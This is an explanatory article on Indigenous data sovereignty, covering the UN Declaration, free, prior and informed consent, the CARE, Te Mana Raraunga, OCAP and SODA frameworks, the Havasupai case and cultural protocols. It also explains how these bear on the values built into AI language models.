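# Indigenous data sovereignty and cultural protocols in deciding AI values

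## Indigenous peoples, collective rights and how values enter an AI model

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of an Indigenous people to govern the collection, ownership and use of its data. Indigenous data here means information in any form from or about a people, its members, lands, language or knowledge, such as a recorded song, a dictionary, a health survey, a gene sequence or a map of burial places. Indigenous scholars and organisations developed the idea of data sovereignty largely in response to how governments and universities had handled such data, and set it out in texts such as the CARE Principles and the charter of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network. The idea now also applies to companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because these companies train their models on text from a vast range of sources and decide how the models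 should answer people of every culture. An Indigenous people may therefore claim a say over what goes into a model, what values it follows, and how it speaks to or about that people.

### Who Indigenous peoples are

No United Nations body has adopted an official definition of "Indigenous". The UN factsheet *Who are indigenous peoples?* lists characteristics instead. The main one is self-identification, which means that a person identifies as Indigenous and the community accepts them as a member. The others include historical continuity with the societies that lived in a place before colonisers or settlers came, strong ties to a territory, distinct social, economic or political systems, a distinct language and culture, and a non-dominant position in the wider society. The factsheet's examples include the Lakota in the United States, the Maya in Guatemala, the Sámi of northern Europe and the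 Māori of New Zealand.

FAO's *Indigenous Peoples*, a page by the UN's food and agriculture agency, adds recognition by other groups or by state authorities as a criterion, but ranks self-identification first. The ranking matters for groups whose own government denies that they are a people. Self-identification requires both a person's own claim and the community's acceptance. A chatbot user who writes that she is Sámi has made the claim, but the model has no way to verify that the community accepts her.

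Indigenous peoples hold collective rights that are distinct from the individual rights of their members. Article 7 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (United Nations, 2007) gives individuals the rights to life, liberty and security of person, and gives peoples a collective right to live in freedom as distinct peoples. Article 33 lets a people determine its own membership and choose the members of its institutions by its own procedures. A collective right of this kind is not a sum of individual ones. If nine in ten members of a people tell a pollster that they would share a ceremonial song, the people has still not decided whether to share it, because no body entitled to decide for it has done so.

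Leaders may use collective rights against members of their own people, for instance against women whom a council excludes. The Declaration partly addresses this risk. Article 44 guarantees its rights equally to men and women, article 34 holds a people's institutions and customs to international human rights standards, and article 46 requires respect for the human rights of all. The Declaration does not specify how to resolve particular conflicts between a people's rules and a member's freedom.

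### The UN Declaration and free, prior and informed consent

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on 13 September 2007. As UN News reported in *United Nations adopts Declaration on Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2007), 143 states voted for it, 11 abstained, and Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against. All four later changed their position.

Arguments about data rely mostly on four articles of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Under article 3, Indigenous peoples have the right to self-determination, which means they decide their own political status and the course of their own development. Article 18 gives them the right to take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures. Article 19 requires states to consult a people's own institutions in good faith, in order to obtain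 their free, prior and informed consent, before adopting a law or administrative measure that may affect that people. Article 31 gives peoples the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their heritage, traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, including genetic resources, oral traditions, literatures and designs, together with the intellectual property in them.

None of these articles mentions data. Leonard, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *CARE Statement for Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, a submission to the UN by a mostly Indigenous group of scholars, treat articles 18 and 31 as the core of the data claim. The claim is easy to make for a recorded oral tradition or a gene sequence, since article 31 lists both kinds of thing. It is harder to make for a table of unemployment rates on a reservation, which is hard to describe as heritage. In that case the claim has to rest on article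 18 and on the effects of decisions made from the table.

The Declaration is not a treaty, and UN News described it at the time as non-binding. *Free, prior and informed consent* (UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, 2018) argues that the Declaration creates no new rights, but spells out how the rights to self-determination and non-discrimination in binding treaties apply to Indigenous circumstances. This argument supports the Declaration's principles better than any particular article, and in practice much depends on domestic law, which can change. In 2019, British Columbia became the first Canadian province to pass an act bringing its laws into line with the Declaration. In August 2026, the province's election agency approved in principle a petition to repeal the act (Powless, 2026, *Elections BC allows petition bid for Indigenous law's repeal to proceed*). Both main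 parties then spoke against the act in the autumn election campaign (Waters, 2026, *B.C.'s Indigenous Rights law is now an election issue*). By the end of October, the premier-designate had promised to repeal it, which Arsenault (2026) criticised in *Apparently, Indigenous Rights Are Too Much for B.C.'s Conservatives*.

Free, prior and informed consent is agreement that a people gives through its own institutions, without pressure, before an action and with knowledge of its effects. The Expert Mechanism's study sets out requirements for each word. Consent is free if nobody has intimidated or manipulated the people, and if the people has chosen its own representatives and helped design the consultation. Consent is prior if the people is approached while the project is still taking shape and has enough time to decide in its own way. Consent is informed if the people has received information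 on the project's nature, scope, reasons, likely harms and reversibility, in a language and form it understands. The agreement must be explicit, and a general statement that omits later phases or the project's full scope is not enough. The parties should also provide for the agreement to be reviewed and renewed. Individual members cannot give this consent on the people's behalf.

Whether a refusal is final is disputed. The words "in order to obtain" in article 19 can be read to mean that the state must only try to get consent. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples takes a stronger view. It holds that the more a measure affects a people's rights, the more say the people must have, and that the state needs the people's consent if the measure would have a significant, direct impact on their life or territory. The Expert Mechanism considers the argument over whether this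 amounts to a "veto" a distraction. In its view, a state that goes ahead after a refusal enters "a legal grey area" and must prove that overriding the people is necessary and proportionate. Commercial gain alone is not a good enough reason.

The study was written about mines, dams and legislation, but two more of its points bear on AI. It lists the commercial use of a people's cultural heritage, including their knowledge, among the projects that need consent. It takes this rule from the lending standards of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment. This is the closest the study comes to addressing a company that trains a commercial model on traditional stories. The Declaration, however, places the duty to consult on states, so a company's obligation has to come from domestic law, a contract or a standard the company has accepted. The study also describes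 a case in which Norway's Supreme Court cited the Sámi Parliament's participation in support of a ruling, although the parliament had not consented. The Expert Mechanism worried that such reasoning would discourage peoples from taking part at all. Consultations with Indigenous peoples about AI face the same difficulty, because attendance is easily counted as agreement.

### The Havasupai blood samples

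The claims about data draw on a history of research, and the case of the Havasupai, a small people who live in the Grand Canyon in Arizona, is among the best documented. *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2010) relies mainly on an investigation that the tribe and the university jointly commissioned. About half of the tribe's adults had diabetes. In 1989 a member asked an anthropologist at Arizona State University for help, and in 1990 the researchers described to the tribal council a project of health education, screening and genetic research, all of it on diabetes. According to *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, a later paper, the council authorised research on the link between the tribe's genes and diabetes.

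The consent form stated a broader purpose, to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". More than a hundred people signed it in the first year or so. From 1991 to 1994 a new collector relied on spoken consent and told donors the study was about diabetes. In all, the team took blood from over two hundred people. Researchers at the university and elsewhere then used the samples for other purposes. Of the 23 papers and dissertations that drew on them, 15 dealt with schizophrenia, inbreeding or ancient migration. The migration work contradicted the Havasupai account of their origin. The tribe found out in 2003, when a Havasupai student attended a doctoral candidate's presentation and asked whether he had the tribe's permission. The candidate had not asked for it and had assumed the project's leader had everything in order.

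The geneticist who led the laboratory work maintained that the project had always had two aims and that the form allowed research on any disease or behavioural disorder. The wording gives her some support on schizophrenia, at least for the donors who signed, but none on migration, which is not a disorder. Individual donors also could not have widened the council's approval by signing the form.

A federal judge dismissed several of the donors' claims, reasoning that people who knew their blood was being drawn had consented to the draw, even if someone had misled them about its purpose. Drabiak-Syed argues that the judge wrongly treated the blood draw as all that the donors had agreed to. In a 2010 settlement, the university paid $700,000, returned the remaining blood and the research documents, and had to list every institution that had received samples. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai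 Indian Tribe Case*, point out that the settlement left open the general question of what counts as adequate consent when researchers store material and later use it in unrelated studies.

Text differs from blood in that much of it is already public, and nobody signs a consent form before a web crawler copies a page. But the same problems as in the blood case arise whenever someone gathers material for one purpose and passes it on for another. Each later user assumes that an earlier one had permission, and findings about the group affect members who contributed nothing.

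### Where data and values enter a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts until the model produces useful text. People shape its behaviour through choices at four points.

To train a model, the developer assembles an enormous body of web pages, books, articles, computer code and transcripts, and the computer adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of a word. The developer's engineers normally decide what to include, what to filter out and how heavily to count each source and language. Their choices are limited by earlier decisions made by the organisations that crawl the web, the publishers who license their archives and the museums that put field recordings online. Values come in with the text, even though nobody writes them down at this stage. If outside ethnographers wrote most of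 what the internet holds on a people's ceremonies, the model will tend to describe those ceremonies as the ethnographers did. The material slightly shifts a great many weights and isn't stored as a separate file, so a developer cannot simply look up one people's stories in the model and delete them.

After this process, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings. In the usual method, raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score well on those predictions. Other AI models now do part of the rating, and hired contractors do much of the rest. The developer's staff decide who the raters are, what guidelines they follow and what happens when they disagree.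 Small peoples are most exposed when raters disagree. If three raters in a hundred think a model should decline to retell a sacred story and the rest prefer the fuller answer, a system that learns the typical preference will learn to tell the story.

Many developers also write rules for the model's behaviour in a document called a constitution or a specification. The rules cover, for example, when the model should refuse a request, how it should treat contested moral questions and whose instructions come first. They take effect mostly through further training, in which people or models use them to write and grade example answers. A small group of employees usually decides what the document contains and which principle takes priority when two conflict, although some developers have consulted the public.

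The last point at which values enter is when the model is used. The organisation that offers the model to the public, often called the operator, can place standing instructions before every conversation, such as "answer in Spanish" or "you are a tutor for a tribal college". The user adds a question, and the system may add further details, such as the user's language, location, earlier conversations, or documents it has just looked up. None of this alters the weights. Operators and users make these choices, but the developer has already decided which details reach the model and which instructions it may override. A community can write instructions for its own service without the developer's help, and if the developer has released the weights, the community can also train the model further. Instructions cannot undo the earlier steps, so a model told not to share a restricted story still has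 whatever it learned of that story in its weights.

### Manner and substantive content

A value deliberation is an organised process in which people discuss or vote on how AI models should behave. Its results can inform the written rules, the raters' guidelines or an operator's instructions. Cultural adaptation means changing a model's answers to suit an audience identified by culture, language or country. A developer or operator can do this at any of the four points.

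An adapted answer may differ from the original in manner, in substantive content, or in both. Manner is how the answer is expressed, including its language, tone, forms of address and examples. Substantive content is what it asserts, recommends, emphasises and leaves out. Suppose a user asks how to record a grandmother's stories and share them online, and the model advises getting her permission, using a good microphone and uploading the files to a public archive. If the model gives the same advice to a user who has said he is Māori, but opens with "Kia ora" and uses an example from a family gathering on a marae, a communal meeting ground, only the manner has changed. If it instead advises him to ask his wider kin whether the stories may leave the family, and no longer suggests the public archive, the addition and the omission both change the content as well.

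Such a change is not necessarily a mistake. The advice about kin may be what this user needs. The first user never received that advice, but it may be good for them too, since their grandmother's stories are also about relatives.

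## What Indigenous data sovereignty means

The advice to ask wider kin before publishing a grandmother's stories assumes that a group can have authority over information one member holds. Indigenous data sovereignty makes that authority a right of peoples, whoever holds the data. Carroll, Garba and colleagues note in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020) that non-Indigenous governments and institutions hold most Indigenous data. In practice, the right is therefore mainly a claim on the archives and databases of those governments and institutions.

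### Governance, privacy, state sovereignty and open data

Indigenous data governance is the set of bodies, rules and procedures through which a people exercises its right to data sovereignty. A people with no research committee still has the right but lacks a means of using it. If a university appoints an Indigenous advisory board but keeps every decision for itself, the arrangement looks like Indigenous governance, but the university remains sovereign because the board cannot make a binding refusal. Definitions vary between documents. The *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Communique* (Maiam nayri Wingara and the Australian Indigenous Governance Institute, 2018) defines governance itself as a right to decide autonomously what data to collect, how and why.

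Privacy law protects individuals. If a hospital removes the names from its files and announces that one valley has the country's highest rate of syphilis, it identifies no patient but stigmatizes everyone from the valley. Siri, Storm Mienna and Axelsson (2026) point out in *Collective interests, health research ethics and data governance for Indigenous Sámi populations* that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, offers only limited safeguards for collective rights.

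On its own, "data sovereignty" usually means that data are subject to the laws of the country where they are stored. Te Mana Raraunga's *Māori Data Sovereignty Network Charter* contrasts this with Indigenous data sovereignty, in which data are subject to the laws of the nation they came from. Canada could secure its own data sovereignty by requiring all health records to stay on Canadian servers, without giving any First Nation a say over them. The Indigenous version is a claim about which laws should apply, since a court in Sydney would normally apply Australian law to a Māori dataset stored there.

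The open data movement seeks to make data free for anyone to use. It overlaps with the FAIR principles, a 2016 standard for scientific data. FAIR data are findable (listed in a catalogue), accessible (available by a stated procedure), interoperable (stored in common formats) and reusable (supplied with a clear licence and an account of their origin). A dataset can be FAIR and still closed to most people, provided that the catalogue states who may apply for access and how. The Open Data Charter, a set of principles for governments, goes further and calls for data to be "open by default". Carroll and colleagues found no equivalent in FAIR. Indigenous critics object that FAIR makes sharing easier without addressing who benefits or how the holder obtained the data.

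### The CARE Principles

Indigenous academics and practitioners and their allies wrote the CARE Principles to answer that complaint. At a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018, they compared nine existing frameworks, including FAIR and several Indigenous ones. They judged that the mainstream frameworks already covered the technical qualities of data well enough, so they focused their own principles on people and purpose. After Indigenous networks and leaders commented on the principles, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published them as the *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019). Each of the four principles has three sub-principles.

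| Principle | Sub-principle | What it asks of a data holder |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Inclusive development and innovation | Help Indigenous communities use and reuse the data for their own projects |
| | Improved governance and citizen engagement | Supply data that let a people plan and evaluate services and see how outside policies affect it |
| | Equitable outcomes | Return a fair share of any value made from the data |
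| Authority to control | Recognising rights and interests | Obtain free, prior and informed consent, both collective and individual |
| | Data for governance | Give the people the data it needs to govern itself |
| | Governance of data | Follow the people's own protocols and let it lead on stewardship and access |
| Responsibility | Positive relationships | Build trust and reciprocity on terms the people defines, and respect its dignity |
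| | Expanding capability and capacity | Help to train Indigenous data workers and build their digital infrastructure |
| | Indigenous languages and worldviews | Provide resources for data grounded in the people's languages, values and experience |
| Ethics | Minimising harm and maximising benefit | Avoid portraying the people in terms of deficit, and judge harm and benefit from its point of view |
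| | Justice | Address imbalances of power and resources, with community representatives taking part |
| | Future use | Record the data's origin, purpose and limits on later use, including consent |

Many of these duties require doing or giving something. For example, a university library might hold recordings of a people's elders from the 1960s. If the librarians lock the tapes in a vault, nobody can misuse them, but the library still fails most of CARE. It owes the people copies, some help in training their own archivists and, on a demanding reading, money for new recordings. The sub-principle "data for governance" requires the library to hand the tapes over to the people, while the similarly named "governance of data" lets the people decide who else may listen.

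The last sub-principle would have mattered to the Havasupai. If each tube of blood had carried a record that the tribal council had agreed to diabetes research, the doctoral candidate who assumed that everything was in order could have seen that it was not. Carroll and colleagues also insist that institutions address all four principles, so a company that pays royalties to a people but ignores that people's refusals does not comply. CARE does not set a figure for a fair share or provide a rule for identifying "the relevant Indigenous community".

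### Te Mana Raraunga's charter and six principles

Māori researchers and practitioners formed Te Mana Raraunga in October 2015 and approved its charter at a marae in Papakura, Auckland, on 5 April 2016. One of their worries was the Integrated Data Infrastructure, a New Zealand government database that links anonymised records about each person across tax, health, education, justice and other systems. According to the charter's appendix, it was unclear how the database would benefit Māori or what power they would have over it.

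The charter calls data a living taonga, something treasured. It bases Māori rights over data on the UN Declaration and on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. It names six concepts, three for governance and three for daily operations. Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) later turned the six into specific demands.

Rangatiratanga, one of the three governance concepts, is authority over one's own affairs. The charter attributes this authority to iwi (tribes) and hapū (subtribes). Applied to data, it covers every stage from collection to reuse, and it requires storage in New Zealand whenever possible. A health agency would need a good reason to choose a cheaper server in Sydney over one in Auckland. Whanaungatanga is kinship and the obligations that come with it. Anyone who holds Māori data is accountable to the groups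 it came from as well as to the individuals, so a laboratory that wants to move old samples to a new project owes the tribe an explanation even if every donor has died. Kotahitanga is unity of purpose, which in data work means collective benefit. A ministry that commissions a database on Māori health would also have to budget for Māori analysts to run it.

The operational concepts set more detailed requirements for datasets. Whakapapa means genealogy. On this view all data have a genealogy, so a record should state where the data came from, why and in what setting they were collected, and who was involved. Under the same principle, categories should serve Māori needs. A hospital that records patients as "Māori" but not by iwi cannot tell an iwi about its own children's health. Manaakitanga is care for others, as a host cares for guests. It forbids analysis that stigmatises or blames Māori,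 and it makes free, prior and informed consent the basis for all collection and use, though looser consent is acceptable if stronger governance compensates for it. For example, a biobank that collected samples years ago on a vague consent form might keep using them if a Māori committee could reject any new study. Kaitiakitanga is guardianship. It places the data under tikanga, Māori customary law and right practice. Māori decide which data are tapu (restricted) and which are noa (open), so an archive cannot apply a single open licence to its whole Māori collection.

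CARE's drafters used Te Mana Raraunga's 2018 principles as a source, and the two texts share some wording. Te Mana Raraunga is more definite than CARE's drafters in that it states a preference about where servers are located and openly accepts that collective rights will prevail over individual rights in some contexts.

### Ownership, authority and relationship

The oldest of the well-known frameworks, OCAP, comes from Canada. In 1998 a committee running a First Nations and Inuit health survey agreed on the principles of ownership, control and access, and soon added possession. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* states that a community owns its information collectively, just as a person owns personal information. Possession means physical control of the data, which the Centre treats as how a community can assert and protect its ownership.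 The Centre registered OCAP as a trademark after finding that researchers and others were distorting it. It also insists that the principles belong to First Nations and are not a general Indigenous code, and that each First Nation may interpret them for itself.

Ownership is just as central in the Australian communique, which more than forty Indigenous delegates endorsed in Canberra in June 2018. Maiam nayri Wingara and the Australian Indigenous Governance Institute define data sovereignty as the right to exercise ownership over Indigenous data. They also list rights to control the whole data system, to hold data structures accountable, and to have data that are broken down to the level of individuals, communities and First Nations, are relevant to self-government, and protect individual and collective interests. Communities may also refuse to take part in data processes that violate these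 principles.

The Saami Council, a cross-border Sámi organisation, adopted *Sámi Ownership and Data Access (SODA)* in 2024. The framework builds on CARE. Four of its five points closely follow CARE's principles, and the fifth gives the Sámi people and their representative institutions a right to ownership, a word that does not appear in CARE's principles. SODA is narrower than CARE, though, because it deals with research data, mainly data that Sámi have helped to produce.

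OCAP, the Australian communique and SODA directly assert ownership. CARE is based on authority but also covers relationships in some depth. Te Mana Raraunga's principles begin with authority but devote the most space to relationships, and its charter cites OCAP as one way of expressing rangatiratanga.

The choice of word affects what a people can ask for. An owner can exclude others, demand the thing back, and license or sell it, so ownership is the most useful idea in a dispute over who keeps blood samples. Ownership fits information less well. A clinic's note may concern a patient, her relatives and her tribe, and if each owns it, each can exclude the others. Universities also often claim to own research data, in addition to being its legally responsible "controllers" under the GDPR. Siri and colleagues note that this may conflict with SODA.

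Sovereignty understood as authority does not depend on ownership. A city can regulate building on land it does not own, and a people could likewise govern the use of unemployment figures about its reservation without showing that the figures are its property. But this authority has little effect unless the holder of the data obeys it. By contrast, sovereignty understood as relationship creates duties that still apply after copies have spread beyond anyone's control, but these duties settle few disputes, because a researcher and a tribe may sincerely disagree about whether the researcher has been respectful.

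The First Nations Information Governance Centre overstates the case when it says that Western society has no law or concept recognising a community's rights in its information. Trade secret law lets a company, which is also a collective, keep its information to itself. A participant in a workshop on genetic research, described below, similarly remarked that Americans accept corporate rights as collective rights but are uneasy about tribal ones.

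### A hospital dataset under four sets of rules

Suppose a hospital in New Zealand holds the records of 50,000 patients, 8,000 of whom are Māori. A university in Australia asks for a copy, without names, to study why some patients return to hospital within a month. Ethnicity is one of the variables.

Privacy law deals with identifiable individuals. If the hospital removes enough detail that nobody could realistically identify the patients, the law's main purpose is met and the hospital can probably send the copy. If some risk remains, the hospital can reduce it with a contract and security measures. The law does not cover what the study may conclude about Māori patients as a group.

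Under FAIR, the hospital should have listed the dataset in a catalogue, used standard codes and published the conditions of access. FAIR provides no basis for choosing between applicants who meet those conditions.

Under CARE, the answer becomes "not yet". The hospital would first have to find out which Māori body can speak for the patients' communities and obtain its consent. It would also have to show what Māori will gain from the study, and let them judge whether a finding such as "Māori patients fail to follow instructions" describes the patients fairly or blames them for appointments that the hospital scheduled badly. The Te Mana Raraunga principles require all of this too, and under them, unlike under CARE, it is also a problem that the copy would leave the country. The university's analysts might have to work on the data through a secure connection to a server in New Zealand.

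The hospital cannot avoid these demands by sending only the other 42,000 records. No Māori data would be sent, but the study would provide no information about Māori patients, who may have the most to gain from better aftercare. If the hospital instead sends a summary table comparing Māori with other patients, the charter still applies, because its definition of Māori data includes data used to describe or compare Māori collectives.

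The Indigenous frameworks are more restrictive than privacy law when an outsider asks for data, but more open when the people itself asks. For example, an iwi's own clinic might ask a hospital how many of the iwi's members returned within a month. If the answer is four out of sixty, privacy law makes the hospital cautious, because people in a small community could guess who the four were. CARE and the Te Mana Raraunga principles favour release, since the iwi needs the figure to plan its services. Both also respect individuals, so a sensible hospital would give the clinic the figure under an agreement not to publish it.

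A similar system already operates in northern Norway. The SAMINOR study surveys health in regions where Sámi and non-Sámi people live, and the university is the data controller. As Siri and colleagues describe it, open platforms list the data with a notice that using them requires the collective consent of the Sámi. The project's board then checks that applicants know Sámi culture, language and society and have the collective consent, that their work fits the study's aims, and that an ethics board has approved it. Successful applicants sign a time-limited contract. Since 2020, a committee appointed by the Norwegian Sámi Parliament has decided whether to give the collective consent. Listing the data satisfies FAIR, and the consent requirement lets the Sámi decide collectively whether to allow their use, which neither FAIR nor the GDPR would have done.

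### People who live away from their nation

About 71 percent of tribal citizens in the United States live outside tribal lands, according to Beans, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection*. Federal policy in the 1950s pushed many of their families into cities. They remain citizens wherever they live, but a tribe's power to regulate research is clearest on its own land, and a researcher who recruits in a city clinic may never go before a tribal review board. *Culturally Responsive Opioid and Other Drug Prevention for American Indian/Alaska Native People* compares a reservation study with an urban one and finds tribal oversight more straightforward on the reservation, where the Cherokee Nation's own board approves the trial and even the university that helps run it must ask the Nation for permission to use the data. Locklear, Korver-Glenn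 and Echo-Hawk (2025), in *Resisting the Institutional Hold*, add that discussions of data sovereignty often leave out people who live off reservations, and that universities ask to keep the data about them.

One remedy is for an urban Indigenous organisation to govern the data. The Tucson Indian Center has served Native people in the Arizona city since 1963. In *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms*, Baysa, Lopez and Fred of the Center recall that for years it collected nearly all its data to answer someone else's questions. Partners In Health's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2024) describes how the health charity and the Center launched a coalition to oversee a data system that Native people would lead and own, and began setting up an advisory council to guide its design. The city's Native residents would help decide what "health" means in the database, and the Center would use the results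 in its dealings with the county health department.

Such a body can speak for the people it serves as clients and neighbours, but not for the nations they belong to. Carroll and colleagues class Indigenous peoples and their nations as rights-holders, whose authority others must respect. They class health organisations and non-profits as stakeholders, whose interests others weigh, because these groups have no inherent sovereignty. In *Best Practices for American Indian and Alaska Native Data Collection*, the Urban Indian Health Institute advises that nobody should release data that identify a particular tribe unless that tribe has agreed in writing. This rule suggests that the Center could govern a table of asthma cases among all its Native clients, but would need the Tohono O'odham Nation's written agreement to publish the row about its citizens.

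At a 2021 workshop reported by Beans and colleagues, 36 people with experience in the field offered another option. A tribal council could take an official position on a study and share it with its citizens in the city, who would then decide for themselves whether to join. This keeps the nation involved with little effort, but reduces its authority over distant citizens to advice.

### Data about several peoples

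If a table has a row for each tribe, each tribe can decide about its own row. Genetic data cannot be separated by group in this way, because peoples with a common history are related and share genes. The workshop's participants pointed out that findings about one group support inferences about others, including groups across a national border. If one people agrees to a study of ancient migration and its neighbour refuses, the researchers will still learn something about the neighbour.

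When a study affects several peoples, requiring consent from only one lets the most willing people decide for the rest, but requiring it from all means that one people could block research another wants, such as a study of a disease common among its children. None of the frameworks resolves this problem. A reasonable approach is to give most weight to the peoples who would bear the consequences of what the study reveals about them. The neighbour's refusal would weigh heavily in the migration study, because the findings could contradict its account of its own origin, but much less in a study of a drug's side effects. The workshop also discussed data trusts, in which a board oversees the use of pooled data. A board with seats for each people would at least give them a place to negotiate.

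### A member who disagrees

If the collective agrees but a member refuses, the member's records are left out, because CARE requires both collective and individual consent. The rules for most Sámi health research in Norway also require both.

Cases where the collective refuses but a member wants to take part are harder. The workshop participants did not think that individual rights override harm to the group. Te Mana Raraunga asks for a balance between the two but does not specify when the collective should prevail. Much depends on how much of the information is about other people. A woman who blogs about living with diabetes reveals little about her cousins. If she gives her genome to an open database, she reveals a good deal about them and about her tribe. If she sells a recording of a song that belongs to her clan, nothing in it may concern her personally. The collective's claim is therefore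 weak over the blog, stronger over the genome, and strongest over the song.

It also matters whom the refusal addresses. A council that tells a university not to use members' genomes limits an institution that has other projects to pursue, whereas forbidding a woman to speak about her own illness directly limits her freedom. A data holder can respect the refusal to the university without helping to enforce the ban on the woman's speech.

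### Objections to the principles

A fair criticism of CARE is that it has no penalties. Siri and colleagues found that, in the Sámi region, only the ethics board in northern Norway formally ensures that researchers have collective consent. Elsewhere, it is largely up to each researcher whether to seek it. Sweden's research council added CARE to its guidance in 2024 without concrete instructions, and Finland relies on self-regulation. But principles gain force when someone with power adopts them. The Cherokee Nation's board and SAMINOR's contracts bind people today, and some First Nations have passed their own privacy laws. Publishers may soon add pressure. *Indigenous Scholars Establish Guidelines for Governance of Indigenous Data in Scholarly Publishing* (Native News Online, 2026) reports that a team led by the Indigenous scholar Lydia Jennings has written guidelines for scholarly publishing.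 All of these measures work on people who still need something, such as access, funding or a publication. They do little against a holder that already has a copy of the data and wants nothing more, so OCAP's insistence on possession is its most practical part.

Another objection is that Indigenous control conflicts with open science. Scientists check one another's work by reanalysing the data, and a people with a veto could use it to suppress an unwelcome result. Defenders answer that CARE complements FAIR, and SAMINOR shows that researchers can publicise their data worldwide while restricting their use. This answers the charge of secrecy but not the concern about the veto. Applied carelessly, CARE's rule against portraying a people "in terms of deficit" could discourage research on a disease simply because the people suffers from it more than others do. The Australian communique's demand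 for detailed data is a partial safeguard, since it includes data on such differences, and the people with the disease have the strongest interest in accurate figures. Still, openness and control sometimes conflict, and supporters of CARE should admit that it gives up some openness in return for consent.

The broadest objection is that nobody knows who speaks for a people. A Māori patient belongs to an extended family, a hapū, an iwi, often several iwi, and Māori as a whole, and each could claim her data. *Indigenous identity identification in administrative health care data globally*, a review of health records, says the principles of data sovereignty include a people's power to decide who is a member, but a hospital's database usually contains only what the patient ticked on a form. Some peoples also lack a body with the necessary mandate. According to *Open science in Sámi research*, the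 Sámi Parliament in Sweden has no mandate to coordinate research or take charge of research data. *Indigenous Peoples and research* counts 574 federally recognized peoples in the United States and over 60 recognized by a state, while others have neither form of recognition and face major barriers when they try to exercise their rights.

The usual reply is that states have the same problem and solve it by procedure. Citizens disagree about who should represent them, but no one concludes that their country has no right to govern itself. Under the UN Declaration, a people chooses its representatives and members by its own procedures, so a data holder has to find out what those procedures are and may not pick whichever group is easiest to deal with. This reply is right about who should decide, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to answer a request this month. Te Mana Raraunga's charter offers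 a stopgap. Where no mandated Māori body exists, the network will use its members' expertise to govern a dataset, and it will support protocols for iwi authority. The network is open to any Māori researcher, business or service provider that shares its charter, and no iwi elected it, so the arrangement is defensible only while it is temporary. Until a mandated body exists, a careful holder would allow uses it can later stop, such as analysis on its own server, and postpone those it can't, such as publishing the records or sending out copies.

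## Cultural protocols: who may know, say and use what

A data holder that has found the right body to ask may not get a plain yes or no. The people might let anyone hear one recording, let only women hear another, and let schools play a third in winter but not in summer. A cultural protocol is a community's rule about who may hold, share or use knowledge, and in what setting. (A 2020 position paper on Indigenous protocol and AI uses the word more broadly, for guidelines on forming and keeping up relationships.)

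### Preferences, manners, licences and secrets

Unlike a personal preference, a cultural protocol is not something one person can drop. If a song belongs to another clan, a singer may not sing it however much she wants to, and both clans can hold her to account if she does.

Cultural protocols govern who may know, say and use particular knowledge, so a chatbot could speak in an appropriate style and still break one. For example, it could greet a user in flawless Māori and then recite another family's genealogy to him. Style and protocol overlap on some occasions, such as a formal welcome on a marae, where custom settles both who may speak and how.

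Copyright comes from state law, protects an author's particular wording or recording, and expires, whereas a protocol comes from the community's own law, covers the knowledge in any wording, and need not expire. The two often give rights to different people. Jane Anderson, co-founder of Local Contexts, which makes labels for Indigenous material, recalls seeing outsiders become the copyright holders of Indigenous peoples' photographs, films and sound recordings (University of Arizona, *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process*, 2025). A community can write a licence to enforce its protocols, as with the Māori Kaitiakitanga licence, but the protocols exist without one.

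Unlike a secrecy rule, a cultural protocol still applies after the material it covers becomes widely known. A community can use Local Contexts' template text for secret or sacred material, reproduced in Oregon Digital's *Local Contexts*, to state that the material "was never free, public, or available for everyone at anytime", even if it has been on a website for years. In a workshop on Wabanaki teachings, described in Connected Minds' *Data as Relation* (2026), Daisy Peter-Paul and Julianna Peter-Paul made the similar point that being able to access information does not make people free to use or share it. Many protocols do not involve secrecy. For example, a community can use the label described in Local Contexts' *TK Verified (TK V)* to confirm that someone has presented its material properly.

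### Rules that depend on person, place, season and purpose

Te Mana Raraunga's principles sort data into tapu (restricted) and noa (open). Tikanga applies the same distinction to people, places and objects. Things are often tapu because of a link to ancestors or death, and can later become noa. Visitors leaving a Māori cemetery wash their hands to remove tapu, and elders may place a rāhui, a temporary ban, on fishing in a bay where someone has drowned. Te Mana Raraunga's charter describes data as a living taonga, as does the Māori technologist Amber Craig. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that Craig also attributes tapu and mauri (life force) to data, and holds that people look after it rather than own it.

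The Māori technology expert Karaitiana Taiuru has turned the distinction between tapu and noa into a policy for organisations that use generative AI (*Developments, cultural appropriation/taxation with Māori in AI and Data Governance*, 2025). Under the policy, staff never put tapu material into a generative AI system. This material includes photographs of the dead, of marae and of carvings; genealogies, including those in traditional narratives, songs and speeches; and anything else that its kaitiaki (guardians) consider tapu. Staff may use noa material once they have labelled it. The policy also allows an organisation to train a model on traditional narratives if the knowledge holder agrees. Staff therefore can't tell whether they may use a story just because a catalogue lists it as a "narrative", and they have to ask its guardians.

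Other protocols depend on the listener. In parts of Aboriginal Australia, some songs, designs and places belong to women's ceremonial life and others to men's, and people learn more as they pass through stages of initiation. Local Contexts has four labels for gendered material, a "general" and a "restricted" one for each gender, so an AI system would need more than a user's gender to determine what it may share.

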